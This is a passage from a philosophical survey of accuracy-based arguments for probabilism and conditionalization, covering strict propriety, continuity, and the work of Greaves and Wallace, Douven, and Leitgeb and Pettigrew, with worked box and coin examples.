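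Joyce argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that people do not choose their credences to get a good score, though talk of options may suggest it, because believing is not an action. On his view, an inaccuracy measure is a tool for evaluating beliefs, and anyone who endorses it is committed to regarding dominated credences as defective. If that verdict seems wrong in some case, he says, the measure does not capture what you value about beliefs.

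### Why require strict propriety?

One defence begins with someone whose credences are rational but who expects other credences to be more accurate. If accuracy is the goal, she ought to switch to those others without any new evidence, which seems absurd. Joyce calls credences like hers "modest" and considers them defective, because holding them gives a person reason to abandon them.

This defence leaves room for updating, even though it implies that you always expect your present credences to be the most accurate. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, argues that strict propriety compares your credences only with other fixed credence functions, not with plans that yield different credences in different worlds. If you are unsure whether a hypothesis is true, you will expect to be more accurate by becoming certain of it if it is true and certain of its negation if it is not. You usually can't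 carry out that plan, because it depends on information you won't have. But you can plan to respond to what you will learn, and strict propriety lets you prefer such a plan to keeping your present credences.

The defence also needs a reason to treat every probability function as potentially rational. Joyce argues that for any assignment of probabilities to the members of a partition, you could have evidence that those are the objective chances. If you knew the chances in a lottery for the boxes, for instance, you should adopt them as your credences. If a measure gave some other credences higher expected accuracy, calculated from your own, pursuing accuracy would mean abandoning the credences your evidence supports. Since the measure should stay the same when your evidence changes, it must avoid this result for every probability function.

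This is a good argument for propositions that have chances, but it is less clear how it applies to propositions about what the chances are, or about laws of nature. It also shows only weak propriety, which says that no alternative should have greater expected accuracy than your own credences, as calculated from those credences. The theorem uses strict propriety, which also forbids ties. In *Strict Propriety is Weak*, Campbell-Moore and Levinstein make this criticism of the main argument for strict propriety, then show that weak propriety entails strict propriety given additivity and strict truth-directedness.

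To see why, suppose that credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain had the same expected penalty, calculated with a credence of 0.6. Given weak propriety, every credence strictly between them would then have the same penalty as 0.8, whether or not it rains. Moving from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore wouldn't reduce your penalty if it rained, which contradicts truth-directedness.

Pruss doubts even truth-directedness when credences can be incoherent. Suppose you have credence 0.50 in heads and 0.50 in tails for a fair coin, and a head injury lowers your credence in tails to 0.49. If the coin lands heads, this is an improvement on a truth-directed measure. But it isn't obvious that you are better off, since you gained a little accuracy on one proposition by becoming incoherent.

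### The charge of favouring probability functions

Strict propriety requires every credence function that obeys the probability axioms to uniquely minimize expected inaccuracy, as calculated from its own credences. It requires nothing similar for credence functions that violate the axioms, such as one that assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Yet an argument for probabilism is meant to settle whether such credences are irrational. John Norton has objected that this difference in treatment biases the argument toward probabilism, and Pruss develops the objection in detail.

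He imagines an opponent of probabilism who has a workable way of making decisions with non-probabilistic credences. If she has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, she would pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 on either, but she would value the two bets together at 1, because together they pay 1 whether or not it rains. She avoids the obvious Dutch book by refusing to add up the separate prices. She can also ask which credences look most accurate by her own standards. If a rational person should not expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, the opponent will want a guarantee that her credences meet this condition too.

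No measure can satisfy both sides. If a measure met the conditions of the dominance theorem, a believer whose credences are not probabilities would find that some probability function is more accurate than her credences in every world, and any sensible decision rule would require her to prefer it. So she will reject one of those conditions, and Pruss thinks she can do so without being irrational. Joyce's appeal to chances gives her a reason to want a measure that doesn't rule out any probability function, but not one that rules out all other credences.

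Pruss adds that strict propriety must hold for every probability function, including any that no rational person could have. Suppose one probability function q is irrational, perhaps because it hinders learning from experience. Suppose we also change the Brier score so that every non-probabilistic credence function has the same inaccuracy as q in each world. Every probability function except q still gives itself a lower expected inaccuracy than it gives any other credence function. Yet nothing dominates q, so nothing dominates the non-probabilistic functions either. An objective Bayesian, who thinks rationality excludes some probability functions, therefore can't simply assume that strict propriety holds for all of them.

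These are serious objections to using the theorem to persuade someone who rejects probabilism. They are much weaker against an argument about how to update a prior that is already assumed to be probabilistic. The rival plan for the boxes involves only probabilistic credences, so a condition that favours probability functions does not favour conditionalization over that plan in the same way.

### Can the argument do without continuity?

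Additivity was the first of the four conditions shown to be unnecessary. Pettigrew claimed that strict propriety and continuity suffice for dominance, but Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found errors in the proof. One was the assumption that a strictly convex function on a closed, convex set must reach a minimum. Such a function has at most one minimum and may have none. Nielsen gave a correct proof that requires continuity only on the probability functions, and Pruss independently found a geometrical one.

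Continuity can't simply be dropped as well. Suppose the measure is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 for each credence on the wrong side of 1/2, where a credence of exactly 1/2 counts as confidence that the proposition is true. This measure is additive, extensional and strictly proper, but discontinuous. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 1.41 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. The probabilistic pair 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.50 in both cases, which is worse if it rains. Every other probabilistic pair scores more than 2.5 in one of the two worlds, because both of its credences are on the wrong side of 1/2 there. So no probability function dominates the incoherent credences.

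Pruss (2023), in *Domination for Finite Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that a weaker form of continuity is enough if all inaccuracies are finite. The measure then needs to be continuous only at regular probability functions, which give every world positive credence. This condition still rules out the jump at 1/2, but it allows a special penalty for giving the actual world zero credence. Such a penalty has some appeal, because conditionalizing can never undo that mistake.

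Pruss (2022), in *A strict propriety argument for probabilism without any continuity assumptions*, replaces continuity with a premise about rationality: if any non-probabilistic credences are rational, then so is a whole class of them. This class includes all those that give certainty to what must be true and, when A and B exclude each other, give "A or B" at least the sum of the credences in A and B. The premise is philosophical and more contestable than the technical assumption it replaces, because an opponent of probabilism could hold that only a few special violations of the axioms are rational.

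*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a formula for every proper way of scoring a single credence, including the discontinuous ones that a continuity requirement excludes. It also proves that if a rule for scoring credences in falsehoods never rewards greater confidence in them, it can almost always be paired with a rule for scoring credences in truths so that the two together are proper. Propriety therefore leaves a lot of freedom in how severely to penalize different errors.

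The dispute over continuity matters for probabilism and for dominance arguments that build on the same theorem. Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalization requires only that the measure be strictly proper, not that it be continuous or additive.

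## The argument from expected accuracy: Oddie, Greaves and Wallace

In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, Graham Oddie (1997) asked why a Bayesian should run an experiment that might change credences she is happy with. There is a well-known answer for cases where she has a practical decision to make. Oddie wanted an answer for cases where nothing practical depends on the result, and the framework he developed also gave him an argument for conditionalization.

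### The value of learning

The practical answer is a theorem that Oddie credits to Ramsey and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose you pick one box and win 1 if the prize is in it. You can pick now, or first find out, at no cost, whether the prize is in box 3. The table divides the expected winnings from each pick between the two possible answers.

| Your pick | Part from worlds where the answer is "not box 3" | Part from worlds where the answer is "box 3" | Total |
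|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Box 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Box 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If you pick now, you are choosing a row, and every row is worth 1/3. If you ask first, you can choose the best entry in each column separately, which gives you 2/3. The same reasoning works for any set of options. Let f(j, k) be the entry for option j and answer k. Then

Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k),

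because the best entries in the columns cannot add up to less than the entries in any one row. The two sides are equal if a single option is best whatever the answer. For instance, if you can only buy or decline a bet that pays 1 on box 1, at a price of 0.60, you will decline it now, and you will still decline it if your credence moves to 1/2 or to 0. The information is then worth nothing to you.

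Good published his proof in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much more evidence. If probability is a logical relation between hypothesis and evidence, both figures are correct, and Ayer asked why we should bet on the basis of the second. Good replied that people who maximize expected utility never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose. Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that went unpublished for decades. Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

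The theorem assumes that you conditionalize. You are sure to choose the best entry in a column only if you weigh the remaining worlds in the same proportions after hearing the answer as you did before. Under the rival plan, the answer can lead you to buy the bet at 0.60, which is an expected loss by your prior probabilities, so you would do better not to ask.

### Cogency and propriety

In Good's theorem, an experiment is worth running if its outcome could change what you do. Oddie replaces the practical utility in this theorem with cognitive value, the value of a state of belief considered purely as a state of belief. He shows that a constraint on this value, which he calls cogency, guarantees the value of learning, so that an experiment is worth running from a cognitive point of view if its outcome could change what you think.

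If we measure cognitive value by accuracy, strict propriety gives the same guarantee. Once you have learned E and conditionalized, your new credences are probabilities, so by strict propriety you expect them to be less inaccurate than your old ones, unless the two are the same. This holds for every piece of evidence you might receive. So, averaging over the evidence beforehand, you expect to be less inaccurate if you learn than if you keep your current credences, provided that some possible result would change them.

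Weak propriety is not enough. A measure that gives every credence function the same score at every world is weakly proper, since no alternative ever looks better than your own credences, but by that measure nobody has a reason to learn anything.

An argument for propriety itself also derives from Oddie's paper. Gallow, in *Learning & Value Change*, sets it out in three premises without endorsing it:

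1. For any probability function, you could have evidence that would make it permissible to hold it.
2. If other credences have at least as high an expected value as your own, you may adopt them, even without new evidence.
3. You may not change your credences without new evidence.

If a measure allowed even a tie between your credences and some others, the second premise would permit a change that the third forbids. The argument therefore leads directly to strict propriety, whereas Joyce's appeal to chances supports only the weak version. Oddie later doubted that proper measures capture everything of value in beliefs, because they give no credit for being close to the truth.

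Oddie describes the new argument for conditionalization as a bonus of this framework. The reasoning about learning used strict propriety to favour your conditional credences over your old ones, but strict propriety also favours them over any other credences, including those of the rival plan.

### Greaves and Wallace's theorem

Greaves and Wallace made conditionalization the main target. They assume that your prior c obeys the probability axioms and that you know which evidence partition you face. The inaccuracy of an updating plan a at a world is the inaccuracy of the credences it would give you there:

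I(a, w) = I(a_E, w), where E is the member of the partition that is true at w.

Pettigrew and Briggs divide the result into two parts. Given strict propriety, all plans that conditionalize on c have the same expected inaccuracy, calculated from c, and every other plan has a higher one. If you ought to choose a plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy, you ought to plan to conditionalize.

To prove this, sort the worlds by the evidence you would receive in them. Since c(w) = c(E) × c(w | E) for each world w in E, the expected inaccuracy of a plan is

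Σ_w c(w) I(a, w) = Σ_E c(E) × [Σ_w c(w | E) I(a_E, w)].

The outer sum on the right covers the members of the partition with positive credence, and the inner sum covers the worlds in E. The expression in brackets is the expected inaccuracy of a_E, calculated from the conditional credences c(· | E). Since these are themselves a probability function, strict propriety implies that the expression is smallest when, and only when, a_E is c(· | E). Your choice for one piece of evidence does not affect the brackets for the others, so the best plan overall is the one that is best for each. Evidence with prior credence 0 adds nothing to the sum, so you can plan any response to it without affecting the total.

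Pettigrew presents this proof alongside Brown's, and the two proofs are almost the same. The main difference is that Brown's theorem allows ties, which strict propriety rules out.

The next table applies the theorem to the boxes, using the Brier score summed over the three propositions that each name a single box. It also includes a plan to ignore the news and another to become certain of box 1 if box 3 is empty.

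| Plan | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Rival plan | 1/8 | 9/8 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Ignore the news | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Become certain of box 1 unless the prize is in box 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

With the Brier score, the penalty for departing from conditionalization on a piece of evidence is the squared distance between the planned and the conditional credences, multiplied by the prior credence in that evidence. The rival plan is therefore worse than conditionalizing by 1/8 × 2/3 = 1/12. In Lewis's Dutch book the guaranteed loss was proportional to the size of the departure, so small departures matter less here than in the betting argument.

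The rival plan is still much better than ignoring the new information. Becoming certain of box 1, however, is no better than ignoring it, because the overreaction cancels the information's entire expected benefit.

These comparisons depend on the measure. If we add up plain distances instead of squared ones, conditionalizing, the rival plan and the plan to become certain all have an expected inaccuracy of 2/3, so the argument against the rival plan fails. According to Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Greaves and Wallace's main theorem does not assume that the measure is proper, so it supports a more general rule, which Greaves and Wallace call quasi-conditionalization. A quasi-conditionalizer works out her conditional credences and then adopts whichever credences have the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from those conditional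 credences. If inaccuracy is measured by plain distance and her conditional credence in box 1 is 3/4, she becomes certain of box 1. She is guaranteed to adopt the conditional credences themselves only if the measure is strictly proper.

Schoenfield also points out that the argument assumes, without stating it, that you are certain you will learn only truths. If you are not certain of this, or if the propositions you might learn do not form a partition, a rule other than conditionalization can minimize expected inaccuracy.

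### Does propriety beg the question?

In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) object to Greaves and Wallace's defence of their condition on accuracy measures. In its weak form, the condition is that someone who has conditionalized should never expect other credences to have been better. As Leitgeb and Pettigrew report the defence, we may assume at the outset that conditionalization is one rational response to evidence, though not that it is the only one. A measure on which conditionalizers should prefer other credences would conflict with this assumption.

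Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply that conditionalization might be rational for some reason other than accuracy, such as protecting you from Dutch books or helping to keep your credences in line with the frequencies of events. If so, a legitimate measure of accuracy could count against it. If we admitted only measures that support conditionalization, we would be assuming that accuracy doesn't conflict with these other virtues, which is part of what the argument should establish.

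This seems to me a good objection to that defence, but strict propriety can be defended without assuming anything about updating. It applies to the credences 1/2, 1/2 and 0 because they are a probability function, and it applies to 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for the same reason. Someone who already had the second set would expect it to be more accurate than the first. So propriety by itself does not favour one response to the news over another. Your prior counts against the rival plan, because it gives boxes 1 and 2 equal weight.

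Propriety still needs an independent defence, and the one that derives from Oddie is not entirely independent. Its third premise forbids you to change your credences without evidence. Conditionalization requires the same thing when the partition has only one member, so that you are certain to learn nothing new. The argument would thus assume the rule in the simplest case and extend it to the rest. A defender of the rival plan can accept the rule in that case, so the argument isn't viciously circular. But a more radical critic, who thinks you may change your credences at any time, has no reason to accept the premise.

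Leitgeb and Pettigrew favour squared distance as the measure of a single credence's inaccuracy. This measure satisfies strict propriety, so they dispute only the justification of the condition. Pettigrew has since revised his verdict on the two arguments, and in *Accuracy and explanation* (2020) he considers Greaves and Wallace's the better one.

### Why your prior should decide

The theorem does not support conditionalizing when the prior violates the probability axioms. Suppose a believer has credence 1/3 in each box but 0.9 in "box 1 or box 2". When she learns that box 3 is empty, the ratio formula gives her 1/3 divided by 0.9, or about 0.37, for each of boxes 1 and 2. But credences of 1/2 still give the lowest average inaccuracy when the worlds are weighted by her credences in them, so the ratio formula does not minimize her expected inaccuracy. She needs some other reason to repair her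 prior, which the dominance theorem for probabilism can supply. Leitgeb and Pettigrew would prefer a single argument for both probabilism and conditionalization.

Even a probabilistic prior may be a poor guide. In the lottery case, you have ignored the known chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. By those chances, the rival plan has an expected inaccuracy of 1/4 and the conditionalizing plan 1/3, but given your own credences you still expect the conditionalizing plan to be more accurate. Pettigrew and Briggs ask why you should judge the plans by your prior. If the answer is that your evidence uniquely supports it, the argument applies only to people whose priors have that support. The other possible answer is that the prior is yours, and it is irrational to choose an option that looks worse to you than another you could have chosen.

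Pettigrew and Briggs object that, on the second answer, the rival plan is foolhardy but not inconsistent. People buy lottery tickets or attempt a career in the arts against the odds, and some of them do well. Likewise, if the prize is in box 1, the rival plan gives you a Brier score of 1/8 instead of 1/2. Pettigrew and Briggs add that some decision theorists reject the rule of minimizing expected inaccuracy because it rules out certain attitudes to risk.

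They also mention a possible reply to the charge of mere foolhardiness. Whatever probabilistic prior you adopt, any plan except conditionalizing on it will look foolhardy by that prior. The rival plan would be right for a prior of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, but if your prior is 1/3 for each box, you will disapprove of it. They concede that this is perhaps enough to make conditionalization a norm of consistency. The combination of that prior and that plan is faulty wherever the prize is, and you can recognise the fault yourself. Still, a combination can be a bad risk by your own judgement without being certain to fail, and someone who buys lottery tickets knowing the odds is in much the same position.

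### What kind of expectation is it?

The word "expected" may also be misleading, because Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the quantity in these theorems is not the accuracy you would expect to have if you adopted the credences in question. The two differ only when your beliefs influence the facts they are about, as in Horowitz's pet example, so the difference does not affect the verdict on the boxes.

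In Carr's case, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will succeed. Your prior credence in success, conditional on this, was 1/2, so conditionalization requires a credence of 1/2 now. But you would succeed if you became certain of success and fail if you became certain of failure, so either certainty would be perfectly accurate. A credence of 1/2 is sure to be somewhat inaccurate. The table gives the average penalty for three credences, scoring only the proposition that you succeed.

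| Credence in success | Squared penalty, averaged by your present credences | Squared penalty, averaged by what would happen if you adopted the credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The middle column uses the method of Greaves and Wallace's theorem. It gives a world the same weight whatever credence you are evaluating:

Σ c(w) I(c′, w).

Decision theorists normally let the weights depend on the option. In evidential decision theory, the weight of a world is its probability on the supposition that you take the option, so the sum becomes

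Σ c(w | you adopt c′) I(c′, w).

Causal decision theory uses your credences about what an option would bring about. Carr shows that both theories recommend one of the two certainties in the handstand case, so both conflict with conditionalization.

If we use an ordinary expectation, we can say that a rational believer is pursuing accuracy, but we have to give up conditionalization in some cases. If we use the fixed weights, we keep conditionalization but can no longer explain why we should care about the result. Carr interprets Hilary Greaves's later work as accepting the first option, though with complications.

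Carr prefers the second option, because a credence of 1/2 seems reasonable. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, and it would be strange if it supported complete confidence in either one but nothing in between. Your past behavior might also give you good evidence that you will stay uncertain. Rational belief, as Carr puts it, aims to match the world and not to mold it. But anyone who takes this option has to explain why the sum with fixed weights matters, and the slogan that belief aims at truth doesn't explain it.

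Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the accuracy programme against such challenges. They hold that we should judge a state of belief by its fit with the world, not by the effects of adopting it. On this view the fixed weights are appropriate because they compare a credence function with the world as you now take it to be. I think this plausibly describes what the theorem measures, though it gives up part of the analogy with practical choice that made the argument attractive.

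### A bonus for good explanations

Igor Douven has defended a rival to conditionalization that rewards hypotheses for explaining the evidence well. Van Fraassen's Peter followed a rule of this kind, and van Fraassen used the Dutch book against it. Pettigrew tests Douven's rule with eleven coins, whose chances of heads are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Someone picks one at random and tosses it ten times, and it lands heads five times. If P is the prior, Douven's new credence in the hypothesis H that the coin has a given chance of heads is

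[P(H) P(E | H) + f(H, E)] / Σ [P(H′) P(E | H′) + f(H′, E)],

where the sum covers all eleven hypotheses. In Pettigrew's version, the bonus f is 0.1 for the hypothesis whose chance of heads is closest to the observed frequency, 0.05 each for two hypotheses that tie, and 0 for the others. Without the bonus, the formula is ordinary conditionalization.

Conditionalizing gives a credence of about 0.27 that the coin is fair, and adding the bonus raises it to about 0.998. (Pettigrew reports 0.97, apparently because he left the prior of 1/11 out of the second calculation.) You can't get the same effect by giving the better explanation a higher prior, as you might when one of two scientific theories is simpler, because which coin best explains the tosses depends on how they turn out.

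The possible sequences of tosses form a partition and the prior obeys the axioms, so Greaves and Wallace's theorem applies. Douven's rule therefore has a higher expected inaccuracy, calculated from the prior, than conditionalization. Douven objects that the theorem considers a single update, whereas we may care about accuracy in the long run, or mainly about the accuracy of our final credences.

Pettigrew answers by extending the theorem. Suppose you will update twice, and you give weights α₁ and α₂ to your inaccuracy after the first and second updates. Your plan's inaccuracy at a world is then

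α₁ I(first credences, w) + α₂ I(second credences, w).

The expected value of this sum is the weighted sum of two expected values. By the original theorem, you minimize each one by conditionalizing your prior on all the evidence you will have at that time. Conditionalizing in two steps produces the same final credences as conditionalizing once on the total evidence, so the best plan is to conditionalize at each step. The same reasoning covers any finite number of updates. Conditionalization therefore has the lowest expected inaccuracy however much weight Douven gives to the final result.

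Douven's second defence of the explanatory rule comes from computer simulations. For each possible bias he simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses and compared the two rules at five points in each sequence. By both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the explanatory rule was usually more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, because the explanatory rule tends to lose by larger margins than it wins by. Douven suggests that we might reasonably prefer the rule that is more likely to be the more accurate one. He also found a practical advantage. If you keep tossing until one of the rules gives some hypothesis a credence above 0.99, and then award a point if the hypothesis is true and deduct one if it is false, the explanatory rule does better on average.

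The practical result is relevant if you have a decision to make that requires a credence of 0.99, such as whether to give a patient a particular treatment. But being more likely to score better than a rival is a doubtful standard for accuracy. If your credence in rain is 0.6, you should think that a credence of 0.7 will probably be more accurate. It has a 60 percent chance of reducing your squared penalty from 0.16 to 0.09, and a 40 percent chance of raising it from 0.36 to 0.49. A credence of 0.8 will probably be more accurate than 0.7, and so on up to certainty. Plain distance had the same defect. Douven could restrict his standard to choices between whole updating rules, but he would have to explain why it is reasonable for rules when it is unreasonable for a single credence.

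Pettigrew grants that Douven has some reason to find the expected-accuracy argument inconclusive, since it assumes that we should minimize expected inaccuracy. He puts more weight on the dominance argument he developed with Briggs, which doesn't need this assumption. It compares Douven's believer with someone who conditionalizes from a different prior. However the coin lands, the second person's prior and later credences, taken together, are more accurate than those of Douven's believer.

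## Leitgeb and Pettigrew's derivation of conditionalization

Greaves and Wallace start from a prior that already obeys the probability axioms. Leitgeb and Pettigrew wanted to derive both probabilism and conditionalization from a single norm, which they call Accuracy: you ought to minimize the inaccuracy of your credences. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I* (2009), they work out how to measure inaccuracy, and in the sequel they derive what follows from minimizing it. Like Greaves and Wallace, they argue from expected inaccuracy. They do not try to show that someone who breaks the rules is, in every world, less accurate than she could have been.

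### Local and global inaccuracy

Local inaccuracy is the inaccuracy of a single credence in a single proposition. Global inaccuracy is the inaccuracy of a whole credence function. To measure it, Leitgeb and Pettigrew treat your credences in the individual worlds as the coordinates of a point. Credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the three boxes become the point (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the world in which the prize is in box 1 becomes (1, 0, 0). Your credence in "box 1 or box 2" is not one of the coordinates, so it doesn't affect your global inaccuracy.

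They assume that local inaccuracy increases with the gap between the credence and the truth value, and that global inaccuracy increases with the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between the two points. They also assume that any function f that is legitimate in one of these roles is legitimate in the other, and that f(0) = 0. If x is your credence in A, and ‖w − c‖ is the distance between the points for w and c, then

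local inaccuracy = f(|v_w(A) − x|), and global inaccuracy = f(‖w − c‖).

Many functions meet these conditions, including distance itself, its square and its fourth power. Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that every candidate except the square and its positive multiples leads to dilemmas.

### Three dilemmas

You can calculate your total inaccuracy by applying f to the distance between the points, or by applying f to the gap for each world and adding the results. The first dilemma arises when the two totals differ. The table compares two sets of credences when the prize is in box 1.

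| Credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of gaps | Distance | Sum of squared gaps | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If f is distance itself, the first set is more accurate when measured by the sum of the gaps, but the second is more accurate when measured by the distance between the points. If f is the square of the distance, the two totals are equal by Pythagoras's theorem.

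Leitgeb and Pettigrew compare the conflict to a puzzle about courts. Three judges may convict only if two propositions, P and Q, are both true. One judge accepts both, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. A majority accepts each proposition, but two of the three judges would acquit.

To see why only the square works, let g be the function that turns squared distance into inaccuracy, so that g(d²) = f(d). If the gaps for two worlds have squares s and t, and the other gaps are 0, the squared distance is s + t. The two totals agree only if

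g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all non-negative s and t have the form g(s) = λs, where λ is a positive constant. So f(d) must be λd².

In the second dilemma, you calculate the local inaccuracy of your credence in one world and add the global inaccuracy of your remaining credences. This total might differ from the global inaccuracy of all your credences together. Repeating the step for each remaining world gives the same sum as in the first dilemma, so again only the square avoids a conflict.

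The third dilemma, which Leitgeb and Pettigrew consider the most convincing, concerns how to improve a credence. The slope of expected inaccuracy, as a function of the credence, determines whether you should raise or lower the credence, and how urgently. Suppose f is the fourth power and you use credences of 1/3 in each box to assess the credences 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. To reduce expected local inaccuracy, you should raise the credence of 0.4 in box 1, but to reduce expected global inaccuracy with the other two credences held fixed, you should lower it. If f has a continuous slope, only multiples of the square avoid all such conflicts.

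These dilemmas trouble only someone who gives both measures equal authority. Leitgeb and Pettigrew admit that a good argument for letting global inaccuracy take precedence over local inaccuracy would defeat all three. They also grant that two totals can differ while ranking credence functions in the same order, yet they require the numbers to match. If you only want to know which credences are best, you have little reason to accept that requirement.

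### What the geometry assumes

Using Euclidean distance is a larger assumption, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew admit they have little to offer in its defence. They mention our intuitions about space, but add that physical space turned out not to be Euclidean. They conclude only that quadratic measures are the legitimate ones relative to this framework.

The choice of distance matters. If we used "city block" distance instead, which is the sum of the gaps, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's other conditions would make that sum the only legitimate measure of inaccuracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. Credences of 1/3 in each box would then have an inaccuracy of 4/3 wherever the prize is, while a credence of 0 in every box would have an inaccuracy of 1. The incoherent credences would therefore dominate the coherent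 ones.

City block distance would also undermine the argument for conditionalization, because it is the plain-distance measure on which the rival plan does as well as conditionalizing.

However, the derivation of conditionalization does not need the three dilemmas. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, proves that it works with any strictly proper measure. Someone who rejects the Euclidean framework but accepts strict propriety for other reasons can still use the second paper's argument.

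### The Accuracy norms and probabilism

You do not know which world is actual, so you cannot simply choose the credences that are most accurate there. Leitgeb and Pettigrew hold that a norm should not demand anything beyond your epistemic reach. They therefore ask you to minimize expected inaccuracy, calculated over the worlds that your evidence leaves open. The second paper's main results use two versions of the norm:

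- **Synchronic Accuracy:** each of your credences should have the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from your present credences over the worlds now open to you.
- **Diachronic Accuracy:** once you have learned something, each of your new credences should have the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from your earlier credences over the worlds still open to you.

Both results rest on one calculation. Let E be the set of open worlds, c the credence function that supplies the weights, and x a possible credence in A. The quantity to minimize is

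S(x) = Σ c(w) (v_w(A) − x)²,

where the sum covers only the worlds in E. Its slope is

2x Σ c(w) − 2 Σ c(w) v_w(A).

In the second sum, v_w(A) is 0 wherever A is false, so only the worlds in which both A and E are true contribute. Setting the slope to zero gives

x = (total weight of the worlds in both A and E) / (total weight of the worlds in E).

The graph of S is a parabola that opens upwards, so this is its minimum. The calculation requires the weights in E to sum to more than 0, but does not require c to obey the probability axioms.

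Theorem 2 applies this to the synchronic norm. Your credence in every proposition must equal the ratio above, with your own credences as the weights. Such credences obey the probability axioms because they are never negative, give 1 to the proposition that is true in every world, and add up correctly for propositions that exclude each other. Conversely, if your credences obey the axioms and you are certain of E, they satisfy the norm. Someone with credence 1/2 in each of the three boxes violates the norm, because the ratio with her own credences as weights is 1/3 for each box.

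This proof also depends on how an incoherent believer calculates an expectation. The person with credence 1/3 in each box but 0.9 in "box 1 or box 2" should lower the 0.9 to 2/3 if she weighs the three worlds by 1/3 each. But if she divides the possibilities into "box 1 or box 2" and "box 3", and weighs them by 0.9 and 1/3, the best credence is about 0.73. Leitgeb and Pettigrew always use individual worlds, which gives a single answer. They acknowledge that they have no general theory of expectation showing that this is the right way to extend the concept to incoherent credences.

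### From old credences to new ones

For Theorem 3, the weights come from a prior that obeys the axioms, and E is what you have just learned. The total weight of the worlds in both A and E is then c(A and E), and the total weight of the worlds in E is c(E). Provided that c(E) is above 0, the credence that minimizes S is

x = c(A and E) / c(E) = c(A | E).

When you learn that box 3 is empty, the sum for box 1 is

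(1/3)(1 − x)² + (1/3)x².

The sum has slope (4/3)x − 2/3, which is zero when x = 1/2. It equals 1/6 there and 5/24 at the rival credence of 3/4.

The norm rules out 3/4 because it does worse on balance, even though it is more accurate if the prize is in box 1. Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, calls a version of the norm "Credal Expected E-Dominance", but this version also compares weighted sums, and a credence function can do worse on that comparison without being less accurate in every world.

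The mathematics is close to that of Greaves and Wallace, who divided the expected inaccuracy of a plan into parts, one for each piece of evidence. Theorem 3 minimizes one such part. But Greaves and Wallace's believer chooses a plan before she learns anything. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's believer already has her evidence and is choosing what to believe now, so she doesn't need a plan or a list of what else she might have learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, the argument therefore directly supports a norm about actual changes of credence.

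That is a considerable advantage if the diachronic norm is acceptable. The argument needs no further premise that rational people carry out their plans. Unlike Lewis's Dutch book and Brown's theorem, it also applies to van Fraassen's believer, who says she will make up her mind when the time comes.

### Are the old credences out of date?

To get this advantage, you must judge your new credences by your old ones. Suppose you learn that box 3 is empty and immediately adopt credences of 3/4 in box 1 and 1/4 in box 2. Judged by these new credences, they have the lowest expected squared error, so you satisfy the synchronic norm. They are faulty only when judged by your former credences, and you may reply that you no longer hold those. Christensen asked of Dutch book arguments why it is worse to disagree with your earlier self than with your sister, and the same question applies here.

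Leitgeb and Pettigrew say the weights come from the "best available belief function". This makes sense if there is a moment when you have the evidence but have not yet revised your credences, because the old ones are then the only ones you have. There is no such moment if new credences are due the instant the evidence arrives, as Meacham argued in his work on the scope of the norm.

A better reply treats the old credences as a step in the justification, whether or not any time passes. You need a basis for choosing your new credences. The new credences can't provide it, because under a strictly proper accuracy measure, any coherent set of credences has the highest expected accuracy when you calculate the expectation using that same set. This explains why you shouldn't use the new credences, but it doesn't show that the old ones are still a good guide.

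A defender of the rival plan disputes this, because she thinks the news should change the relative weights of boxes 1 and 2. Leitgeb and Pettigrew point out that their norm does not explicitly require you to keep your credences conditional on E, a requirement known as rigidity. It only requires you to restrict attention to the worlds in E, and rigidity follows from solving the minimization problem. This is strictly correct, but the credences come out equal, at 1/2 each, because the sum already weights the two boxes equally, at 1/3 each. If you doubt that the old ratio should stay the same after the news, you have the same reason to doubt those weights.

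So the argument should not persuade someone who rejects the authority of the prior. Accepting that authority is not enough to establish conditionalization, though, because the old weights combined with city block distance would also have permitted 3/4.

### Why do the excluded worlds drop out?

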